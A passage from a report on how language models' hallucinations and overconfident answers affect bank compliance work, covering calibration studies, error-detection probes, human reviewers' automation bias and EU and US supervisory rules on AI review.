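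The most recent test is also the closest to compliance work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models a folder of synthetic financial documents and asked them 41 questions, three times each. To say whether a fund may increase a position, for example, a model has to find the investment mandate in force that day, its concentration limit and the fund's current value, each in a different place. The table shows results for two of the models when given the full folder, including irrelevant documents.

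| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | Right | Claude Fable 5: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 118 | 81% | 81 | 89% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 33% | 26 | 65% |
| 60–79 | 2 | 0% | 5 | 100% |
| Below 60 | 0 | n/a | 6 | 17% |

In its top confidence band, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% on average, 17 points above its accuracy. If a bank sent every answer with stated confidence below 90% to a reviewer, the reviewer would read 37 of Claude Fable 5's 118 answers and catch 14 of its 23 errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer would read five of 123 answers and catch four of 26 errors. The two models were about equally accurate, but only Claude Fable 5's stated confidence would be much use for choosing which answers to review.

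These figures are rough because they come from only 41 questions. The automatic grader also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it marked some right answers wrong when a date or an amount was in an unexpected format. Across all six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but that share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

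### Asking again, and what repetition hides

Asking the same question several times avoids relying on the number a model writes about itself. The best-known way to score the results is semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed to find confabulations in their narrow sense. It works in three steps: collect several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

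H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is each group's share of the answers. Take the earlier question of how soon a firm that holds client money must report fraud by its staff. If six of ten answers say one business day and four say five, H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67, which signals doubt. If all ten say the same in ten different wordings, they form one group and H is zero. A measure that compared only the wording would see ten different answers.

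*Hallucination Detector*, a lay summary of the research, reports an average AUROC of 0.79 across five datasets and six models, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for P(True).

A zero doesn't mean the answer is right, because the method can't flag a mistake that a model makes every time. Retrieval may turn some unstable errors into stable ones, since a search that misses the clause with the shorter deadline will miss it every time. That would make the check less useful in the retrieval systems that banks prefer. A firm that runs its model at a temperature close to zero, as Unit21 does, would have to collect the samples for this check at a higher temperature.

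Asking a different company's model can break the repetition, but Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions, which limits how much this helps. On a scale where zero means unrelated failures, the average correlation between their results was 0.43, or 0.21 under the provisional regrading.

### Wrong eight times out of eight

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common stable errors are in questions about company filings, and whether anything else gives them away. The main test used three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and about 6,100 questions from FinQA. Each model received an extract from a filing, found one to three numbers in it and calculated something such as a percentage change. It answered once by always choosing the most probable token, then eight more times with some randomness. Wang counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats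 matched it. (To save computing, Wang repeated only a sample of the right answers and weighted the results to match the full set.)

Wang then trained a probe for each model to score how likely an answer is to be right. The probe takes the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, averages them over the answer's tokens, and computes a weighted sum of the averages, using weights learned from graded answers. The last two columns compare the probe with the best single signal from the model's output, either token probabilities or P(True), on unanimous answers only.

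| Model | Right overall | Unanimous answers | Wrong among the unanimous | AUROC, best output signal | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 72% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Qwen was the most accurate model, but its errors were the hardest to detect. About 62% of them were unanimous, meaning that Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked, compared with 44% of Gemma's and 13% of Llama's. Across all answers, self-consistency therefore separated errors from correct answers well for Llama (an AUROC of 0.82) and poorly for Qwen (0.65). A firm that replaced Llama with Qwen would lose much of the benefit of repeating a question to check the answer.

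Wang ran the same comparison on TAT-QA, a smaller set of questions about tables in annual reports. Across both sets, the best output signal scored 0.55 to 0.63 on unanimous answers, while the probe scored 0.68 to 0.77. But the probe's lead on TAT-QA is uncertain because each model gave only 44 to 74 wrong unanimous answers there, and for two of the three models the lead's margin of error includes zero.

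Two of Wang's controls affect how to read the probe's score. In a pilot, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights still reached 0.63, presumably because the surface of a text gives some hint of its difficulty. So 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. Wang also probed the activations before the model began to answer, and that probe reached 0.70 to 0.73 on unanimous FinQA answers. Much of what the probe detects must therefore be how risky the question is, and seeing the answer adds at most 0.04.

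The probe was most useful for calculation errors, where the model had the right numbers but combined them wrongly. It scored 0.70 to 0.74 on these, while a combination of all the output signals scored 0.50 to 0.56. Its lead was smaller when the model had picked the wrong item or period, the most common kind of mistake in newer models.

A reviewer needs to know how many errors they will find in a day. Suppose Qwen answers 1,000 FinQA questions, about 301 of them incorrectly, and the reviewer has time to check 200 answers.

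| Order of review | Errors found | Share of all errors | Errors left in the 800 unread answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 20% | 241 (30%) |
| Lowest P(True) first | 111 | 37% | 190 (24%) |
| Most suspect by probe first | 135 | 45% | 166 (21%) |
| Perfect ranking | 200 | 66% | 101 (13%) |

The probe finds 24 more errors than P(True) for the same amount of review, but a fifth of the unreviewed answers are still wrong. For Llama, the probe does no better than the combined output signals.

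To use such a probe, a bank needs the model's weights, which rules out models it can reach only through a provider's interface. A probe trained on one of the two question sets lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC on the other and usually did worse there than the output signals, so each task needs its own probe and its own graded answers. Wang tested only numerical answers and switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. The study doesn't show whether a probe would find a missing condition in an answer about a rule, or how it would work on a much larger model.

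### The 92% reduction

One published claim is far more impressive than any of Wang's results. Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, announces in the subtitle a method that cuts the hallucination rate by 92%. The method combines semantic entropy with a comparison of token probabilities:

lift = ln P(answer given question and evidence) − ln P(answer given question alone)

If the evidence gives revenue of $81.8 billion, that figure should become much more probable when the model is given the evidence, while a wrong figure such as $94.2 billion should not. A small or negative lift in an answer's probability suggests that the answer doesn't come from the evidence. A logistic regression combines the lift, the entropy and five related measurements into one score.

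Singha prepared one correct and one false answer to each of 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls. The false answers had a changed number, a swapped name, a reversed direction or an invented fact. The method scored all 200 answers with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo. Of the 60 answers (30%) it rated safest, two were false (3.3%). Of the 60 that semantic entropy alone rated safest, 26 were false (43.3%), so the method's error rate was 92% lower.

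Half of the answers were false, so choosing 60 at random would let through about 30 false ones. The comparison is therefore with a method, entropy, that did hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The design seems to guarantee this, because entropy is calculated by repeatedly asking the model the same question with the same evidence. The correct and false answers to a question share that question and evidence, so both get the same entropy.

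The reduction also requires discarding 70% of the answers. When Singha kept 90% of them, 44.4% of the kept answers were false, compared with 51.1% using entropy alone. No method could have done better than 44.4%, because discarding 20 of the 200 answers leaves at least 80 false ones among the remaining 180. The detector did very well on this test, and the small reduction shows how much the headline figure depends on the share of answers discarded.

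The bigger problem is that Singha's procedure created these mistakes by editing correct answers, rather than collecting errors GPT-3.5-turbo had made. The model will usually assign an altered number a low probability, whereas its own errors were probable enough for it to generate. If it copies last year's revenue from the neighbouring column, the evidence contains that number and may well raise its probability. Wang's test used the models' own errors, and token probabilities were a much weaker signal of error there.

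Singha acknowledges most of this, describing the paper as a controlled study of a mechanism, calling for tests on naturally occurring errors, and warning that one of its measurements penalizes contradictions of the kind planted in the false answers. Claude 3 Haiku didn't supply token probabilities, so Singha substituted rough estimates, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

### Why the stated number leaves information out

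Wang's probes show that a network's activations contain some information about likely errors. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why a model's stated confidence reflects so little of this information. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, a single weighted sum of the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts. Another weighted sum predicted the model's stated confidence.

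Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between these two directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy and its stated confidence largely separately. But almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the low similarity is weaker evidence than it appears.

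A second comparison is more informative. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its chances and didn't solve the problem, the two directions agreed slightly, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, they were opposed, reaching −0.63. (The two extremes come from different layers.)

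This suggests asking for the model's confidence in a separate request, which any firm can try. Separating the requests may matter less for stronger models. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested worked through each life-table question and rated their confidence in the same response, and their ratings were close to their actual accuracy.

Miao and Ungar also used the finding to correct the model's stated confidence. Their system reads the accuracy signal, then adds a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations until the stated confidence matches that signal. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Like a probe, the method needs access to the model's weights.

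### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can change the confidence a model states, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for stating confidence accurately. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one stated with 10% confidence.

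A different group from the author of the probe study, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compared several remedies on Qwen3-8B. One adds the Brier score to the reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, and this score does so with a penalty that grows with the stated confidence.

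In practice, this reward gives models almost no chance to learn when to state low confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model produces, and before training, fewer than 5% of responses from the three models examined stated a confidence below 50%. After training with this reward, Qwen's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

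Wang and colleagues therefore add a step called CalibSFT before the reinforcement learning. They collect 50 attempts at each question and give each attempt a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the attempt's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on a selection of these attempts in which every confidence level appears equally often. All the training questions were mathematical, so the general questions in the table show how well the effect carries over to other subjects.

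| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | General questions: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Brier reward | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On general questions, CalibSFT alone cut the calibration error by almost half and made the ranking worse. A vendor could advertise the first result truthfully to a bank that needed the second. The full combination improved both, but its calibration error on general questions was still twice as high as on mathematics. (Wang and colleagues also report that the AUROC stayed flat while they trained with the Brier reward. That is hard to square with the rise from 0.72 to 0.82 in their final results.)

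*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains models with the Brier score but without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability for every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each number and averages the penalties, weighted by those probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "20", the loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.58. Training then shifts probability towards "20". Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

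The method needed only 2,000 examples and four minutes on four graphics processors. Averaged over five question sets, it cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.28 to 0.11 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67. Li and colleagues also trained the small model to rate answers from GPT-4o, whose weights they didn't have. The ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.10, while the AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.63. As with CalibSFT, calibration improved much more than ranking.

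None of these experiments used regulatory questions or alerts. A bank could train on its own closed cases, but it would have trouble proving that the result was good enough for sanctions work. To be reasonably sure that clearances at 99.95% confidence are right that often, it would need to check about 6,000 of them and find no errors. These would have to be hard cases, such as customers with common names and no birth date on file. Somebody would also have to establish whether each customer really was a different person from the one on the sanctions list, which the file doesn't settle.

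## Whether human reviewers catch the errors, and what supervisors require

Nearly every system described so far relies on a person at some point. How much this protects a bank depends on how many of the model's errors that person catches. If a model makes 200 serious errors, reviewers who catch 90% of them miss 20, while reviewers who catch 40% miss 120.

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, long before language models existed. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

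### Following a wrong suggestion

One of the clearest experiments comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade.

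| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These were trained specialists who had the evidence on screen. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong.

Studies closer to office work give more mixed results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a reasoning model, with a legal tool that used retrieval, or without AI. Although the students were responsible for what they handed in, their work still contained some of the reasoning model's fabrications. Students with the retrieval tool handed in about as many fabrications as students without AI, which suggests that retrieval can reduce the number a reviewer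 has to catch.

Auditors can also trust a machine too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. A compliance analyst with the same tendency might dismiss a correct escalation because a model made it.

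These experiments give good reason to expect reviewers to miss errors, but none involved people clearing sanctions alerts or approving suspicious activity reports, so a bank can't assume its own reviewers would catch errors at the same rate.

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the model is usually right. In American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*, the head of a lending fintech recalls executives justifying a choice with "the LLM said I should do this". These accounts describe what people in the industry have seen or fear, but they don't show how often errors get through.

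### What confident wording does to a reader

A reader who can't check an answer judges it partly by how it sounds. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence implied by the model's internal probabilities. It calls the difference the calibration gap. If a model's probabilities imply that 70% of its answers are right and readers expect 85% to be right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

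People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' own probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence reduced both problems. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

That remedy works only if the model's confidence signal is reliable. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the new wording could sound as certain as the old.

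Explanations and sources seem to differ in how they affect people's reliance on a model's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

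This supports designs that put a citation next to each claim, such as Guo and colleagues' display of the source's figure beside the answer's. The benefit probably depends on whether a reviewer can spot the error by checking the source. A reviewer who opens the flower-shop file will see that the deposits total €24,200, not €29,200. But the assistant that wrongly answered "five business days" cited a genuine clause, so checking the citation would make the reviewer more confident in a wrong answer.

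A bank could test its own reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts, varying whether reviewers see an explanation, a citation or both, and counting how many errors each group catches. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong amounts, since a reviewer may be good at catching one and bad at catching the other.

### The alerts that nobody reads

In many designs, people review only the alerts that the model escalates. In the earlier example of 100,000 alerts, a system with a 2% miss rate escalates 5,093, including those for 98 of the 100 listed people. Even reviewers who judged all 5,093 correctly would miss the other two listed people, because the system cleared those alerts without sending them for review.

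Review of this kind improves precision but can't lower the miss rate. It also gives the bank misleading feedback, because staff saw only the listed people the system had caught, so their records would show no misses. If the bank later adjusts the model using those reviewed cases, it will have no examples of misses, the mistake that matters most.

People often miss what an automated aid fails to flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups' instruments showed the same information.

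Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images similar to airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a customer file differs from searching an image, but wrongly cleared alerts are much rarer than one in a hundred.

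### How many cleared alerts to sample

The obvious answer is to have people read a random sample of the cleared alerts. If a share r of the cleared alerts is wrong, a sample of n contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

The 2% miss rate is a share of the listed people, not of the clearances, so only two clearances in the example are wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to set r = 0.02, which gives 149 alerts, a number one person could read in a couple of days.

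| What is wrong | Errors among the 94,907 cleared alerts | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the clearances | 1,898 | 149 |
| 2% of the listed people | 2 | about 73,700 |

At five minutes per alert, 73,700 alerts take about 6,100 hours to review. The formula assumes a very large pile of alerts. If the pile's size is known and it contains only two errors, the sample must include at least about 78% of it. These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they recognise only half, a bank that has them read every cleared alert has only a 75% chance of finding at least one of the two errors.

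Planting test cases takes much less work. The bank adds made-up customers who should match the list, with the usual spelling variants and date errors, and counts how many the system clears. It again needs 149 cases, because every planted case is a true match. If the system escalates all 149, the bank can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of such cases. To show that the miss rate is below 0.2%, the bank would need 1,497 planted cases and no misses.

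Planted cases can only include disguises that somebody at the bank has thought of, and Huyut's trial showed how a small bug in generating them can distort the result. So a bank should also read real clearances, chosen deliberately. It could start with customers who have no birth date on file, names that are close transliterations of a listed one, and alerts on which repeated runs disagreed. If 3,000 clearances fit that description, reading them all takes 250 hours. The saving depends on the errors being in that group, and even the best ranking in Wang's tests left more than half of the errors unread. A small random sample of the rest is still worth reading to check for large, unexpected failures.

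### What EU law will require

The EU has written human review of such systems into law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets anti-money-laundering duties for banks and many other businesses, and it applies from July 2027. Its provision on automated decisions, in *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), allows firms to adopt decisions that come from AI systems on three conditions:

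- The system may process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's rules on customer checks.
- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

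The article doesn't explicitly list clearing an alert. But a bank that clears an alert about an existing customer is arguably deciding to continue the relationship, and a supervisor might well read the article that way. On a narrower reading, a person would have to approve turning a customer away but not clearing an alert, which would protect customers from unfair refusals but do nothing to stop the bank from missing criminals.

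The article doesn't define "meaningful" either. Someone who approves hundreds of drafts a day without opening the files has intervened in some sense. Osterrieder and Baals, in *When the AI Hallucinates, Who Pays?*, discuss a similar problem in Swiss data protection law, which gives people rights over decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They argue that if an officer relies on a model's output without checking it independently, the process is in fact automated, regardless of the procedure manual. By that reasoning, the best defence of a human-review step would be evidence of the errors reviewers catch.

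The customer's right to challenge a decision does not cover reports to the authorities, so the flower-shop owner couldn't use it to point out that a report overstates the deposits by €5,000. The bank's reviewer may be the last person able to correct the figure before an investigator relies on it.

### What US supervisors expect

US banks have had supervisory guidance on the use of models since 2011. The Federal Reserve, the deposit insurer FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced that guidance in April 2026. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers model development, testing, monitoring and vendor products. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also rescinds a 2021 statement on managing the risks of models used in anti-money-laundering systems.

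The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. In a sanctions system where code compares birth dates and a language model judges names, neither part would be in scope. A statistical classifier like OCBC's would be in scope if a US bank used it. Even for models in scope, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

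Banks' legal duties did not change, so a bank that fails to report a suspicious customer has still broken the rules, whatever software cleared the alert. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks themselves. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, has asked for a review of whether existing guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). By June, regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI but were not yet being prescriptive, according to unnamed sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

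The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Since an executive order in the autumn, the agency has used "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm increases, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

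Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework, which distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves each output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice may depend on the volume of work, the possible harm and whether the bank can reverse a mistake.

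For compliance, perhaps the most useful part concerns monitoring, which may look at rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. That describes a wrongly cleared sanctions alert exactly. But the framework consists of things a bank "may" or "could" do. As Morrison Foerster note, it sets no enforceable standards. (The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, so the framework itself had a human in the loop.)

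State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a similar approach. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### No authority has set an error rate

Other authorities mostly apply general duties to AI. FINRA reminded US brokers in its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its existing rules, including the duty to supervise, cover generative AI as they do any other tool. Its oversight report for 2026 does mention hallucinations, and gives misreading rules as an example. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

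In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on managing AI risk, under which controls would be in proportion to the risk of each use. In an August 2024 circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stages of customer-facing generative AI. The circular is about protecting consumers, so it has little to do with an internal alert queue.

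None of these documents sets a binding accuracy figure or a maximum hallucination rate. Osterrieder and Baals compared the EU, Switzerland, the UK and Singapore and found no provision specific to hallucination in any of them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a measurable standard. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and providers to declare the figure and how they measured it, but it leaves the figure to the provider. A single average can also hide differences between types of error. Osterrieder and Baals give the example of a model that gets 2% of names and 5% of numbers wrong and invents 0.1% of its citations. Its risks differ from those of a model with a uniform 3% error rate, but the Act treats the two alike.

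It is doubtful that the AI Act's accuracy rule covers most of these systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, with an explicit exception for detecting financial fraud, and doesn't mention banks' money-laundering checks. Osterrieder and Baals read the high-risk category more broadly. They also expected the duties to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

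Without an official figure, a bank has to choose its own error limit and be ready to defend it. Separate limits for missed cases, invented facts and missing conditions would be sensible, because a single total would let a good score on amounts offset a bad one on missed sanctions matches.

### Which errors create which liabilities

Osterrieder and Baals define a hallucination as any output that would lead a reasonable compliance officer to a decision they would not have made with accurate information. They sort hallucinations into four types and ask who would be responsible for each under EU and Swiss law. The table uses their ratings and, where possible, examples from earlier in this report.

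| Type | Example | Can a reviewer detect it? | Bank's liability | AI provider's liability | Care expected of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A name copied wrongly from a company register | Yes, from the source | Primary | Low | Ordinary |
| Numerical | Deposits of €29,200 instead of €24,200 | Yes, from the source | Primary | Low | Ordinary |
| Fabricated | A section 9.3 that doesn't exist | Only with knowledge of the rules | Primary | Significant | Heightened |
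| Unsupported | A founding date that isn't in the file | Hardly | Primary | Low | Reduced |

The definition isn't quite consistent with the types. If an unsupported claim happens to be true, accurate information would have led to the same decision, so the claim isn't a hallucination under the definition. Yet Osterrieder and Baals include such claims in the unsupported type, with good reason, because a compliance file must be based on documents. The definition also seems to cover the "low" risk rating in the flower-shop draft, which is an error of judgement under the definitions discussed earlier.

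Three fictional cases show how liability might work. In one, a model misreads the surname of a company's owner, a senior official at a European bank, as a more common French name. The check for politically exposed persons (people whose public roles call for closer scrutiny) therefore finds nothing, and the model adds that there is no sign of political exposure, although it ran no search for one. The compliance officer could have caught the wrong name by opening the register, so the officer's bank is plainly negligent for missing it. The bank has a better defence for accepting the statement about political exposure, which no document contradicted.

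In another case, a model invents a Swiss circular, with a plausible number and a CHF 5 million limit, that exempts certain cryptocurrency clients from normal checks. Three experienced officers who don't know that field accept it, and the client turns out to be laundering ransomware money. To catch the error, the officers would have had to establish that the circular didn't exist. Without a complete index of the regulator's circulars, that is harder than comparing a name with a document.

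In the last case, a model records a transfer of CHF 125,000 as CHF 12,500. The bank reviews transfers to risky countries only above CHF 25,000, so nobody checks this one or files a report. Swiss law punishes a negligent failure to report with a fine of up to CHF 150,000, and an intentional one with up to CHF 500,000. Osterrieder and Baals consider this the clearest case because the correct amount was in the payment message. But the link to the offence is weaker than they suggest, because the correct amount would have led to a review, and the reviewer might have found nothing suspicious.

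Their conclusion that the bank is primarily responsible in every case is convincing. A firm that must check its customers keeps that duty when it buys software to help. Their view that fabricated rules would also make the provider liable is much weaker. It relies partly on a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. It also relies on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which compensates private individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. A fine on a cryptocurrency exchange is none of these, so the exchange would probably have to seek compensation under its contract with the provider.

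The ratings for detection are also judgements, as the paper contains no measurements. Osterrieder and Baals call human oversight effective for wrong names and amounts because the correct ones are in the source, though the radiologists also had the correct answer in front of them. A court that asked whether a reviewer could have caught an error would usually find that they could, which is awkward for a bank whose reviewers usually don't. Osterrieder and Baals recommend two of the safeguards described earlier: checking amounts near a legal threshold without a language model, and requiring a source for every element of the output. A bank can also negotiate an indemnity for invented rules, which might recover some of its losses but would not change its duties to the regulator.
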